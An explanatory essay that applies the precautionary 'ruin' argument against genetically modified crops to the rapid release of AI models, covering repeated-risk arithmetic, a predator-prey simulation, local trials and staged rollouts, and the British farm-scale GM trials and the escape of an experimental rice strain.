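# Rapid Global Release and Local Testing: The Ruin Argument from Genetically Modified Crops Applied to AI

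## What does the argument against rapid global release say?

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting while the science is unsettled. Governments adopted its best-known version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, they should not postpone cost-effective protection merely because scientists lack full certainty. Critics call the rule a blunt instrument for blocking whatever some lobby dislikes. In *Risky Business*, the philosophers Rupert Read and David Burnham partly agree, since nobody ever has full scientific certainty and a rule worded that way seems to apply to everything.

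Read had already helped to write a narrower version. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reserve the principle for actions that might destroy a whole system beyond recovery. Anyone proposing such an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and nobody has to prove harm first. Nassim Nicholas Taleb wrote *The Black Swan*, a book on rare and extreme events. His co-authors are Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute. Their main example is genetically modified crops, and much of their objection is to how fast and how far the crops spread. In nature, they argue, a change begins in one place and spreads slowly, so a bad one dies out near where it began. A company can sow an engineered crop across continents before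 anyone has time to find out what is wrong with it. The text is a working paper from October 2014, listed as under revision on Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues' project page, *The Precautionary Principle*.

The working paper covers crops and nuclear power but not artificial intelligence. An AI developer, however, can also release a new product to much of the world within days. An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from patterns in large amounts of data instead of from hand-written rules. An update is a new version of a model that replaces the old one. A staged rollout is a release that starts with a small share of users and widens in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, already applies a precautionary principle to AI, on the grounds that the possible harm is extreme and its likelihood is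 unknown.

### Ruin and repeated exposure

Ruin, a term from probability and insurance, means a loss from which the system cannot recover. A gambler who loses his whole fortune, for example, cannot place another bet. In biology the equivalent is extinction. Taleb and colleagues depict ruin as an absorbing barrier, a line that ends a process as soon as the process touches it. They are concerned with collective ruin. A farmer's decision to risk his own farm is mostly his own business, but a policy maker is responsible for the whole population.

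The mathematics concerns what happens when people take a small risk of ruin again and again. Suppose that each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the same every time and independent of the other exposures. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*. The chance of surviving *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

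Taleb and colleagues consider a 0.01% chance of ruin per exposure (*p*), which most people would call negligible. The cumulative chance rises to about 10% after 1,000 exposures and about 63% after 10,000, where their plotted curve stops. After 50,000 it passes 99%. For any *p* above zero, the cumulative chance approaches 100% as exposures continue, provided that *p* does not shrink too quickly.

This is why the authors reject the defence that a risk is a "one-off". The reasoning that justifies taking the risk today will also justify taking it tomorrow, and taking it every time ends in ruin. Read and Burnham give the example of jumping off a two-storey building: a person who does it once may well walk away, but a person who keeps doing it will die. So the authors would have us treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable. They exempt ordinary natural variation because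 the earth has survived trillions of such variations a day for three billion years, so the probability that any one of them ends everything must be practically zero.

The authors also reject cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals. They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity. Gains are finite and cannot balance it. This holds even if the best estimate of the probability is zero, as long as there is some doubt about that estimate. On this reasoning, doubt about a scientific model is a reason for more caution. The authors argue, for example, that people who distrust climate models should want stricter climate policy, because a wider range of possible outcomes includes worse ones.

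Experience can't settle the matter either. We normally learn about a hazard by suffering it and preparing for the next time, but after ruin there is no next time. According to this argument, appealing to a clean record is like calling Russian roulette safe because the last pull of the trigger did no harm.

### Local harm, systemic harm and the shape of the tail

If every risk were a risk of ruin, nobody could do anything, so most of the paper is about distinguishing risks of ruin from other risks. Local harm stays within one part of a system, and the rest can continue and learn. A forest fire can be terrible for the forest, for example, but a river or a mountain range keeps it from spreading across the globe. Systemic harm spreads through connections or strikes all parts at once. In the financial crash of 2008, firms depended on one another so heavily that a shock in one area cascaded through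 the rest. The figures since the 1980s had looked calm, and people who relied on them mistook the calm for safety.

The argument also distinguishes thin-tailed from fat-tailed quantities. Human weight has thin tails because no adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so no single person can matter much to the total weight of a crowd. Wealth has fat tails, and one individual can own more than the poorest two billion people together. A bad total comes from many small misfortunes adding up when tails are thin, but from the largest single event when they are fat. Formally, *S* is the sum of *n* independent draws from a distribution and *M* is the largest of them. Taleb and colleagues call the tails fat when the ratio P(*S* > *x*) / P(*M* > *x*) approaches 1 as *x* grows, which means that an enormous total is almost always due to one enormous draw.

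Whether harm stays local or spreads affects whether its distribution has thin or fat tails. Many independent effects tend to average out, by the central limit theorem. When events in one place alter events in another, the effects can reinforce each other, the theorem no longer applies, and a single deviation can dominate. The paper holds that nature has thin tails at the scale of the planet because oceans, deserts, mountains and climates keep most variations where they started. Mass extinctions are the exception. They come millions of years apart, and the paper attributes their reach to air and sea, which carry the effects of a meteor or a volcano around the world. Trade and travel now also carry some effects between places, and the paper uses a predator-prey model to support its claim that the risk of extinction climbs steeply as connections multiply.

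They set the two kinds of risk side by side. In plainer words than theirs, the contrast runs like this:

| | Ordinary risk management | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of the harm | Local | The whole system |
| Afterwards | Recovery is possible | No recovery |
| Parts of the system | Independent | Interconnected |
| Tails | Thin | Fat |
| Source of the change | Evolution, bottom-up tinkering | Human design, top-down engineering |
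| How to decide | Evidence, costs against benefits | Avoid it whatever the benefit |

A second table sorts risks into four quadrants by whether exposure is local or systemic and whether the tails are thin or fat. Local exposure with thin tails is safe. Systemic exposure with thin tails permits calculated risks. Local exposure with fat tails permits risks under rigorous management, because the damage can be heavy but the system survives. The precautionary principle governs only the fourth quadrant, where exposure is systemic and tails are fat. In the other three, precaution still matters, as in the early case against cigarettes, made before the evidence was conclusive, but other considerations can outweigh it.

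### Why breeding passes and gene insertion fails

Defenders of modified crops often say that farmers have been altering plants for thousands of years. Taleb and colleagues answer by distinguishing two processes of change. Bottom-up tinkering consists of many small, separate trials whose failures die out where they occur. Top-down engineering designs a change in one place and then applies it widely, without a long history of selection in its surroundings. When the biologist Trevor Charles objected that crop breeding is itself artificial, they agreed in their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), but said they had never objected to artificiality. Breeders select plants by their traits and change the genes only as a result, whereas engineers target the genes directly.

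The plainest difference between natural mutation and genetic engineering is speed. A mutation in the wild begins in one organism and must compete for many generations to become common, which it seldom does. The authors write that the number of copies "is increased only gradually" while the mutation's success is still in doubt. A seed company can multiply an engineered variety at once, without this gradual competition. By 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans in the United States were genetically modified. The authors add that selection can weed out bad variations only up to a certain rate, so it can't keep up when changes come faster.

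Over those slow generations, people also learned which plants were safe by eating them for centuries. This mattered because potatoes and tomatoes belong to the nightshade family, and many wild potatoes are toxic. The paper contrasts this with putting a fish gene in a tomato, a combination that breeding would not produce. It acknowledges that genes move between species in nature, but the transfers we now find are the tiny fraction that survived long selection. Inserting a gene alters many interdependent things in the plant at once, so a regulator who examines only the added protein learns little about the rest. Controlled tests also do not reproduce the enormous number of conditions that a product meets in use. The paper lists medicines, among them thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx, whose worst effects came to light only after doctors had prescribed them widely. Most of those harms were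 local and the drugs could be recalled, but the paper argues that a recall would come too late for a systemic harm.

The argument also concerns how far a failure can spread. When a farmer breeds a bad variety, it fails in that farmer's fields and the neighbours keep their own. A modified crop can cross with its wild relatives, after which nobody can separate the two. The paper compares modified crops with invasive species. An invasive species has at least one home where other species evolved alongside it and held it in check, but no ecosystem evolved with the engineered plant.

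Monoculture, the planting of one variety over large areas, makes these risks worse because a single fault strikes every field at once. The authors give the example of the nineteenth-century potato famine, which involved no genetic engineering. Charles accused them of conflating monoculture with genetic engineering. They replied that the two are separate sources of risk that multiply each other, and that they would like to see more diverse planting in any case.

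The boundary between genetic engineering and conventional breeding is less clear than the example of a fish gene in a tomato suggests. In the same reply, Taleb and colleagues cite a 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that ranked techniques by their likelihood of causing unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest were forms of genetic engineering, but the riskiest was mutation breeding, which uses chemicals or radiation, and one engineering method ranked below ordinary cross-pollination. Taleb and colleagues respond that the ranking concerned effects on genes, while they worry about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems, where scattered small mutations are closer to what nature already produces. Biologists, including the Parrott Lab at the University of Georgia, have contested the crop argument more broadly.

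Nuclear power, which many readers would expect to fare worse than corn, comes off better. Its harm grows faster than its quantity, in the way that one fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten falls from one metre. Small amounts in separate places are therefore much less dangerous than the same amount together, and the worst accident at a small installation stays far short of global. Researchers have also studied the hazards at length. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle such a risk, provided that people do it carefully, and only nuclear energy on a large scale would call for the precautionary principle. A modified plant reproduces and spreads, so on the authors' account even a small planting is a systemic exposure. (Taleb disclosed that an association of the American nuclear industry had paid him for lecturing on risk.)

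### What the authors would allow

The paper denies that its argument is hostile to progress, which it says has always come from tinkering with bounded mistakes: "local failure serves as information for improvement." It finds the same pattern in engineering. Conventional projects depend on planners knowing future conditions, which they do not know in complex settings. One attempt to modernise the American air traffic control system cost between 3 and 6 billion dollars, and its managers abandoned it without changing any part of the system because they could not evaluate the risks of switching over. Other engineers have turned to platforms on which people introduce small changes and test each one extensively in real use. The paper credits this method with the success of the Internet, Wikipedia and the communities that write iPhone apps. Bar-Yam (2003), in *When systems engineering fails*, had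 recommended it a decade earlier, with competing groups exploring in parallel and trying out several variants in the field.

Taleb and colleagues accept two remedies for actions that carry a risk of ruin. The first is to put up barriers that stop a shock from spreading, so that people can decide and experiment locally and any damage stays local. The second, for cases where such barriers don't exist or would themselves do harm, is to evaluate the action for global harm before it goes ahead, using scientific analysis that is "meticulously validated". They would rather remove a dangerous activity than add a new intervention to counteract it, because the intervention brings its own side effects.

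Under this argument, a staged rollout counts as a barrier only while problems among the early users don't spread to others. A developer who cannot contain those problems would have to complete the full evaluation before releasing the model to anyone.

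## Why does trying things locally protect a whole system?

Taleb and colleagues cite a predator-prey model that Bar-Yam had built eight years earlier with Erik Rauch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, asked how much long-distance movement an ecosystem can survive if most of its organisms stay local.

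### Predators and prey on a grid

The model's world is a square grid of sites, 250 on each side in the main runs. Each site has four neighbours, and the edges wrap round so that no site lies on a border. A site can be empty, hold prey, or hold prey that predators are eating. Time passes in steps, and three probabilities govern each step:

- *g*, the regrowth rate, is the chance that prey spread into an empty neighbouring site.
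- τ (tau), the reproduction rate, is the chance that predators spread into a neighbouring site that holds prey.
- *v*, the depletion rate, is the chance that predators finish the prey on their own site and die out, leaving it empty.

Prey do not reproduce while predators are eating them. The values of *g* and *v* stay fixed during a run, but τ can evolve. Occasionally a predator's offspring have a slightly higher or lower τ than their parent, and they pass the new value on. A strain is a line of predators with the same τ.

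A high τ gives predators an immediate advantage because they reach the prey before slower predators do. If every predator could reach every prey, the fastest strain would always win, and mutation would push τ up until the predators had eaten all the prey and starved.

On the grid, a fast strain also does well at first. But it spreads mostly near where it arose, so it uses up the prey around it and starves. Prey from outside grow back into the empty area, and slower strains elsewhere, which never met the fast one, survive. Mutation keeps producing fast strains and they keep dying out this way, while τ settles at a value the prey can sustain.

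Rauch, Sayama and Bar-Yam (2002) measured how slow this correction is in *Relationship between Measures of Fitness and Time Scale in Evolution*, using settings at which τ settled at 0.3. They let mutants arise with any τ between 0.2 and 1 and counted their descendants. After one generation, the mutants with the highest τ had the most offspring. Strains with high τ began to shrink after about 30 generations on average, but they did not fall behind the 0.3 strain until about generation 180 or later. A comparison after 50 generations would therefore have favored strains that later died out.

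The correction also requires a large enough grid. On a small grid, a fast strain can take over every site before its food runs out, leaving no slower strain to recolonise the empty sites after it dies out. Rauch and Bar-Yam found a minimum grid size below which predators and prey could not coexist. The more predators a fast strain produces before it dies out, the larger the grid has to be.

### Adding long-distance links

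Rauch and Bar-Yam then connected distant places by rewiring each link between neighbours, with probability *p*, to a random site. At *p* = 0 all contact is local, and at *p* = 1 the population is completely mixed. They ran the model 11 times at each value of *p* and counted the runs in which predators and prey still coexisted after 100,000 generations.

Survival did not decline gently as links increased. Up to a certain density of links, predators and prey coexisted in nearly every run, and beyond it they coexisted in almost none. Rauch and Bar-Yam call the point past which fewer than half the runs survive the critical density. Its value depends heavily on how fast prey regrow and how fast predators use them up:

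| Depletion rate (*v*) | Prey regrow at 0.05 | Prey regrow at 0.1 | Prey regrow at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.3 | No collapse at any density |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

(The published table heads the middle column 0.01, which must be a misprint, since the runs used 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.)

At a depletion rate of 0.2, a population with slowly regrowing prey collapses once about one in a thousand links is long-distance. If the prey regrow four times as fast, the population survives until almost half the links are long-distance.

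Long links are dangerous because they let a fast strain escape before it starves. As *p* rises, fast strains escape more often and the average τ goes up. Past the critical density, they replace the slower strains everywhere and then run out of prey. A fast strain also lives longer in a larger prey patch, which gives it more chances to jump to another. The critical density falls roughly as patch area to the power −1.5, so doubling the area cuts it to about a third.

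The pattern also held with a different form of link, in which only the predators travelled, each time to a new random site, much as airborne germs do. At a depletion rate of 0.2, the critical density for slow-growing prey rose from 0.001 to 0.005, and fast-growing prey no longer collapsed at any density.

These results are partly reassuring because many of the simulated local ecosystems lasted despite some travel. Earlier work on networks had suggested that they hardly could, since a very small share of random links makes a local network behave, in some respects, as if everything were mixed. But Rauch and Bar-Yam warn that a system that already has a good deal of mixing may collapse after a little more, with little warning. A system's survival at one level of connection is therefore weak evidence that it will survive at the next level up.

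### How far the model reaches

Taleb and colleagues use the model to support a claim about extinction in general, but its mechanism is specific. The strains copy themselves, mutate, and exhaust a resource that regrows, and a faulty medicine does none of these things. The protection from locality also depends on the damage falling on the strain that causes it. If fast predators emptied only other strains' territory, they would keep spreading, and distance would just slow them down. When a new product harms people other than those who profit from it, somebody has to notice the harm and stop the product.

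Predators die out more often than the prey, which suffer heavy losses but only sometimes disappear. *Transition to extinction* (Bar-Yam, 2016) recasts the predators as germs, and in that version the entire host population dies, a stronger result than the one from 2006. Bar-Yam also concedes that the model leaves out how people respond to an epidemic. Unlike anything on the model's grid, people can cut a link once they see a threat spreading along it. Many airlines stopped or reduced flights to West Africa during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and he suggests this as one possible reason why so few cases appeared elsewhere.

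*Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al‐Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) questions models with one predator and one prey, because they predict violent local booms and busts that field biologists seldom see. Most animals eat several kinds of food. In the paper's own model of a whole food web, predators still evolve restraint, but for a different reason. An over-aggressive species wipes out its best food, survives on worse food, and dies out, possibly much later, when something else changes, such as the arrival of a disease.

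Evidence from disease supports the model better. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments on how harmful parasites become, concludes that parasites evolve to spread less, and probably to harm less, when they can reach fewer hosts, for example because places are poorly connected. The reviewers knew of no experiment that contradicted this prediction, except in cases where the harm depends on parasites cooperating, but few experiments had measured the quantities in the theory. The idea that separation holds back the most aggressive strains therefore has fair support, while the evidence for a sudden threshold comes mainly from simulation.

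### One region before a hundred

Simple arithmetic shows that the advantage of trying things locally does not depend on biology. Suppose an industry keeps releasing new variants of a product, each with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that destroys any system that adopts it. If the industry releases every variant everywhere at once, the chance of total loss after 100 variants is, by the repeated-exposure formula, 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

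Now suppose the same world has 100 separate regions and each variant is tried in one of them first. The trial reveals a flaw 95% of the time, and the variant then goes no further. The other 5% of the time, the flaw goes unnoticed and the variant spreads to every region. The chance that any one variant destroys everything falls from 1% to 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. After 100 variants, the chance of total loss is about 5% instead of 63%. After 1,000 variants, it is about 39%, while releasing all 1,000 everywhere would have made total loss practically certain.

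Local losses stay harmless in the long run only if the system recovers between them. Among 1,000 variants about ten will be flawed, and the trials will catch nine or ten of them, each after it has ruined one region. If those regions never recover, nearly a tenth of the world is gone. They need some way to recover, as on the grid, where prey from neighboring patches refill an empty one. Taleb and colleagues make a related point with a coffee cup. Millions of small earthquakes only make it wobble, because it recovers fully from each one, but a single large one breaks it.

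Releasing variants faster can also cancel the benefit of trials. A trial that misses one flaw in twenty cuts the risk per variant by a factor of twenty. But if trials reassure the industry so much that it releases twenty times as many variants, the total risk is the same 63% for 2,000 variants with trials as for 100 without them.

The example has assumed so far that the regions are really separate. Let *f* be the chance that a variant is flawed, *m* the chance that the trial misses the flaw, and *c* the chance that the damage leaks out of the trial region before anyone can stop it. The risk of total loss per variant is then

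*f* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*)

With *f* at 1%, *m* at 5% and no leaks, the risk per variant is the 0.05% used above. If one flaw in ten leaks, that risk rises to 0.145%, and the chance of total loss after 100 variants rises from about 5% to 13.5%. With that much leakage, even a trial that never missed a flaw would leave a risk of 0.1% per variant, twice the risk from the imperfect trial with no leaks. So beyond a certain level of leakage, the industry gains more from better separation than from better detection.

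### Why a small risk is still too much

Cutting the chance of disaster from 63% to 5% is a great success by ordinary standards. Under the strict argument, though, the trials only delay ruin, because each variant still carries a 0.05% risk of it, and the total risk climbs past 39% towards certainty if the industry keeps releasing variants for long enough.

One way to limit the total risk is to keep improving the trials. Suppose the industry learns enough from each trial to cut the miss rate by 1% of its current value, from 5% to 4.95% and so on. The risks of all future variants then add up to no more than 5%, however many there are. This is the exception mentioned earlier, in which the risk per exposure shrinks fast enough. It is demanding because, by the thousandth variant, the trials could miss only about two flaws in a million.

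Another solution is never to let a variant reach every region, so that a flaw the trial missed could destroy some regions but not all of them. This is closer to what protects the predators and prey, because their grid always stays local and no strain is ever everywhere at once. A staged rollout is local only until its last step, which gives everyone the same version and removes the barrier that made the trial safe. The drawback of permanent separation is that regions also go without one another's best variants.

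The industry could also reduce the 1% itself by examining variants more thoroughly before any trial. Taleb and colleagues accept this remedy where barriers are impossible, but they doubt that examiners can foresee everything that happens in use. In practice, then, the choice is usually between risks of different sizes. Arithmetic cannot settle whether to accept a staged release that could still end in ruin but is far safer than a release to everyone. People who accept the argument in its strict form will reject such a release, while people who think that every available option carries some risk of ruin will compare the numbers.

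### What makes a trial local

The argument by Taleb and colleagues, the grid and the regions example together imply six conditions for a trial to count as local, though the paper does not list them. The harm must stay inside the trial, appear during it, be measured, be reversible, resemble what full use would bring, and be able to stop the expansion.

For a local trial to protect the whole system, the harm must stay inside the trial area and appear before the trial ends. The first condition follows from the leak term in the formula, and from the fast strains, which survive the damage they cause by moving elsewhere. The second is necessary because a slow harm looks like success at first. The fast strains led for well over a hundred generations, so anyone relying on a shorter trial would have chosen them.

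A local trial run by people protects the whole system only if they measure the harm. In nature, a fast strain that has eaten all its prey dies whether or not anyone is watching. When people run the trial, a harm that no one records has the same effect as a harm that never appeared, and the variant goes on to the next region. A failed strain on the grid stops spreading because it is dead, but a failed product keeps spreading until somebody withdraws it. The people in charge must therefore be able and willing to halt the expansion when the result is bad, because the trial protects nobody if they have already decided to go ahead.

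Local damage must be reversible, because otherwise the losses from caught flaws accumulate, as ruined regions do. Nobody can reverse the ruin of the whole system, so containment has to prevent it.

Resemblance is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. A trial in one region can mislead because that region differs from the others or because the trial is small. Taleb and colleagues warn that when harm grows faster than the dose, a pollutant may look safe because people have observed it only in small doses. On the grid, with slow-growing prey and a depletion rate of 0.2, predators and prey would usually both survive a trial at a link density of 0.0005, but at 0.002 the predators would usually die out and leave the prey badly depleted. The conditions also conflict, because the more completely a trial region is sealed off, the less it resembles a connected world and the less it can reveal about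 harms that come from connection.

### Experiments on society

Philosophers of technology have reached a similar list by different reasoning. Ibo van de Poel of Delft University of Technology treats the arrival of any new technology as an experiment on society, because nobody can know all its effects in advance. He starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing technology gradually and learning along the way. He takes this idea from several thinkers, including Karl Popper, who preferred social experiments in a limited part of society to revolutions, and Charles Lindblom, who argued that planners with limited knowledge do best by taking small steps and using trial and error.

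Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, sets out sixteen conditions for doing this responsibly. He derived them from four principles of medical ethics (avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, be just), and compared them with the codes that govern research on human subjects, such as the Nuremberg Code. Several of them match the conditions of a local trial:

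| Condition of a local trial | Closest of van de Poel's conditions |
|---|---|
| Harm stays inside the trial | Contain risks as far as reasonably possible; scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm |
| Harm appears during the trial | No direct counterpart |
| Harm is measured | Monitor data and risks; make clear who is responsible for monitoring |
| Harm can be undone | Harm is reversible or, if that is impossible, people receive compensation; avoid becoming locked in to the technology |
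| Trial resembles full use | Only in part: scale up deliberately, to improve learning |
| Result can stop the expansion | Be able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment |

Van de Poel does not say how long an experiment must run, though he recognizes that time matters. He notes that people have learned a great deal about reactors from more than fifty years of nuclear power, but very little about storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

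*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025), which Van de Poel co-wrote, fills part of the gap by turning his conditions into procedures for testing AI tools in schools. Researchers would first consult the people affected, then run small tests in controlled settings, and then repeat field experiments with representative samples of pupils, so that the test groups resemble the wider pupil population. They would also measure long-term effects and look for side effects they had not set out to study. The team recommends these steps for every such tool, and would make them compulsory where a teacher at times hands over control to the software. The article is conceptual and does not test the procedures themselves.

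The larger difference concerns ruin. Van de Poel asks for containment "as far as reasonably possible" and accepts compensation where harm is irreversible. This makes sense for a town that hosts a failed experiment, but it doesn't help if the whole system is destroyed, because nobody is left to compensate. He also regards his conditions as a framework for debate rather than a checklist, and as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, but Taleb and colleagues allow no such override when ruin is possible. Van de Poel distrusts precaution based on scenarios of unknown probability. He thinks that dramatic ones, such as tiny self-copying robots consuming all matter on the planet, draw attention away from more likely problems.

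Van de Poel's list also covers fairness, which the six conditions leave out. In the regions example, one region suffers each flaw so that the other ninety-nine do not have to, and the industry could meet all six conditions while choosing the same poor region every time. Van de Poel requires that the people in the experiment know about it, have some influence over how it runs, and can withdraw. A democratically legitimate body must approve it, vulnerable people must get extra protection or a particular benefit, and the hazards and benefits must be fairly shared. He does not require each person's consent, because any one person could then block a collective experiment, however large the benefit to everyone else.

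## Were genetically modified crops spread without local testing?

European law had required field tests of modified crops for thirteen years when Taleb and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the ecological effects of releasing modified organisms are "not tested empirically before release". Their claim was wrong about Europe and about half right for the United States. They also wrote that companies sell food from modified crops without first testing it on people.

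### The step-by-step rule

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) governs the release of genetically modified organisms into the environment. It opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the binding articles. Under the "step by step" principle in recital 24, developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each new step only if the evaluation of earlier steps supports it. Under recital 25, nobody may bring a modified organism to market without satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect.

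This is a staged rollout required by law, except that a public authority, not the developer, decides whether to expand the release at each stage. The developer must notify a national authority, submit an assessment of the environmental risk, and wait for consent. After sale, the developer must follow a plan for detecting delayed and unforeseen effects. The first consent lasts only for a fixed period, and under recital 45, ways to retrieve the organisms should be sought in case a severe risk appears.

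The European legislators had much the same worry as Taleb and his co-authors. They invoked the precautionary principle in Article 1 and warned in recital 4 that living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, with effects that may be irreversible. But Taleb and his co-authors concluded that even a small planting exposes the whole system, while the legislators thought that people could learn from small releases before allowing larger ones.

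American regulators did not require developers to expand planting in stages. In the early 2000s, a developer who wanted to run a field test could notify the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), and had to keep the test plants apart from other crops. To sell the crop, the developer asked for "nonregulated status", which APHIS granted if it found that the plant posed no plant pest risk. Endres and Gardner (2006) point out in *Genetically Engineered Rice* that this "approval" ended the department's oversight, although the food and environmental agencies could still impose limits. The developer could then go from test plots to any acreage without another evaluation. Consulting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about food safety was voluntary.

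American developers tested their crops outdoors, but on a small scale. When British scientists began planning much larger trials in 1999, nobody had done a large ecological study in the countries that already grew genetically modified, herbicide-tolerant (GMHT) crops, according to Squire's *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*. Squire, who helped to run the British trials, adds that comparisons on small plots had found very little ecological effect from the modified plants themselves.

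### Britain's 266 fields

A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a spray that kills most other plants, so a farmer can spray late in the season, when the weeds are already large. In the late 1990s seed companies announced plans to sell such crops in Britain. English Nature, the government's adviser on conservation, was worried about the weeds, because insects and birds feed on them and their numbers were already falling. Farmers grow beet, maize and oilseed rape (canola) as break crops between years of cereals, and those breaks were probably the last general opportunity for broad-leaved weeds to recover.

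The government therefore paid for an experiment, the Farm Scale Evaluations, before any commercial planting. Researchers split each field in two, and the farmer sowed a conventional variety on one half and the modified variety on the other. The team had calculated from older data that it needed 60 to 75 fields per crop to distinguish an effect from variation in weather and between sites. It used 266 fields in all, chosen to represent the range of British arable farming. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that reused the data, reports that the researchers collected invertebrates twice a season with a suction sampler at fixed points 2 and 32 metres into the crop. They also counted weeds and weed seeds.

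They published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003 and for winter oilseed rape later:

| Crop | Fields | Modified half compared with conventional half | Government's response, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies | Oppose cultivation |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies | Oppose cultivation |
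| Maize | 68 | More weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies | Agree in principle, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | About as many weeds, but more grasses and fewer broad-leaved plants | Results not yet available |

The differences came from the spraying. On conventional beet and rape, farmers spray mostly around sowing time, which kills the first flush of weeds. A later flush grows up beneath the crop and sets seed. The modified crops let farmers kill that later flush too. The density and weight of wild plants, and the seed they left behind, were between a sixth and a third lower in the modified beet and rape, according to the review *Herbicide resistance and biodiversity*. The loss also affected the animals that eat weeds and their predators. In maize the effect was reversed because conventional growers used atrazine, a much more effective herbicide than the one sprayed on the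 modified crop.

The small-plot trials had not revealed this because they tested the plant alone, while farmers would use it with its spray. They therefore did not meet the condition that a trial should resemble full use. Supporters and opponents of the crops both claimed support from the results. CORDIS's *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* quotes an industry group that declared modified maize ready for commercial growing and a Greenpeace scientist who saw proof that the promised benefits did not exist.

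The trials did stop an expansion. In January 2004 the government's scientific advisers warned that growing the beet and rape as in the trials would harm weed populations (Times Higher Education, *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial*, 2004). On 9 March the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that Britain would oppose both crops anywhere in the European Union under the spraying regime used in the trials. She accepted the maize on condition that farmers managed it as in the trials or in some other way that did no environmental harm, and that the companies holding the European consent monitored changes in the herbicides used on ordinary maize (Hansard, 2004). The companies would need to submit new evidence to renew the consent in 2006.

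The maize result was the weakest. The European Union was phasing out atrazine, so the trial had compared the modified crop with a farming method that was about to disappear. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), a parliamentary committee called the comparison invalid and wanted new trials before any planting. Beckett answered that independent scientists had reassessed the data and that the result held. The dispute soon lost its practical importance because, at the end of March, Bayer CropScience, the only company authorised to grow modified maize in Britain, gave up its plans. It blamed the government's constraints for making the crop uneconomic.

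Containment was imperfect even in this careful experiment. A gene for tolerance to another herbicide appeared at low levels in conventional rape that the researchers had sown, and routine testing found an antibiotic-resistance gene in some of the modified seed. Squire judged the ecological effect of both to be very minor. In a separate study of how far rape pollen travels, his institute found no distance at which cross-pollination stopped, even after several kilometres. Rape seed also survives in the soil. In 2003 his team advised that farmers who sowed rape in the former trial fields after only two years could not be sure of keeping stray modified plants below 1% of the crop, and the government asked them not to sow it. Maize, by contrast, has no wild relatives in Britain and leaves no plants that survive from year to year. Whether anyone could remove a modified crop after release therefore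 depended on the species, which is a reason to judge crops one at a time.

### The rice that left its trial

LLRICE601 was a strain of long-grain rice that tolerated the herbicide glufosinate. Aventis CropScience began field tests in Puerto Rico in December 1998 and later tested it in Louisiana, Mississippi, Arkansas and Texas. APHIS's *Draft Environmental Assessment* records nine notified tests, the last in 2001. The strain was a backup for a nearly identical one, and the company dropped it without applying to sell it. Bayer then bought the business.

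In January 2006 Riceland Foods, the largest rice cooperative in the United States, found traces of engineered DNA in the 2005 harvest. It first suspected that the DNA came from fragments of maize or soya picked up in shared transport. After further samples tested positive in May, Bayer identified the source as LLRICE601, and the Department of Agriculture announced the discovery in August. Japan banned American long-grain rice, and the European Union began testing shipments. Endres and Gardner found that rice futures prices dropped sharply but recovered within weeks, and never fell below their level of the year before.

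Investigators spent more than 8,500 staff hours on the case and visited more than 45 places, but could not establish how the rice got out. Their best clue was a Louisiana State University research station where scientists had grown the experimental strain alongside commercial ones, as Leonard (2007) reported in *Investigation fails to locate source of engineered rice in food supply*. One of the commercial strains was Cheniere, the variety later found to contain the experimental rice. According to a summary by the Korea Rural Economic Institute (KREI), the two were grown 210 feet apart in 1999, 3,000 feet apart in 2000 and 165 feet apart in 2001. These distances were well above the American standard for keeping seed rice pure, which required only 10 feet, or 50 feet if growers scattered the seed. Rice also mostly fertilises itself, and its pollen lives for ten minutes at most.

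Endres and Gardner suggest several other routes, including leftover plants from an earlier season, birds, floodwater and a mix-up during seed processing. Nobody could check them, because no seed samples of Cheniere from 1999 to 2002 had survived and, according to *Probe Into Tainted Rice Ends* (Weiss, 2007), relevant documents had been lost or destroyed. The inquiry also found a second strain, LLRICE604, in another commercial variety, and how it got there is also unknown.

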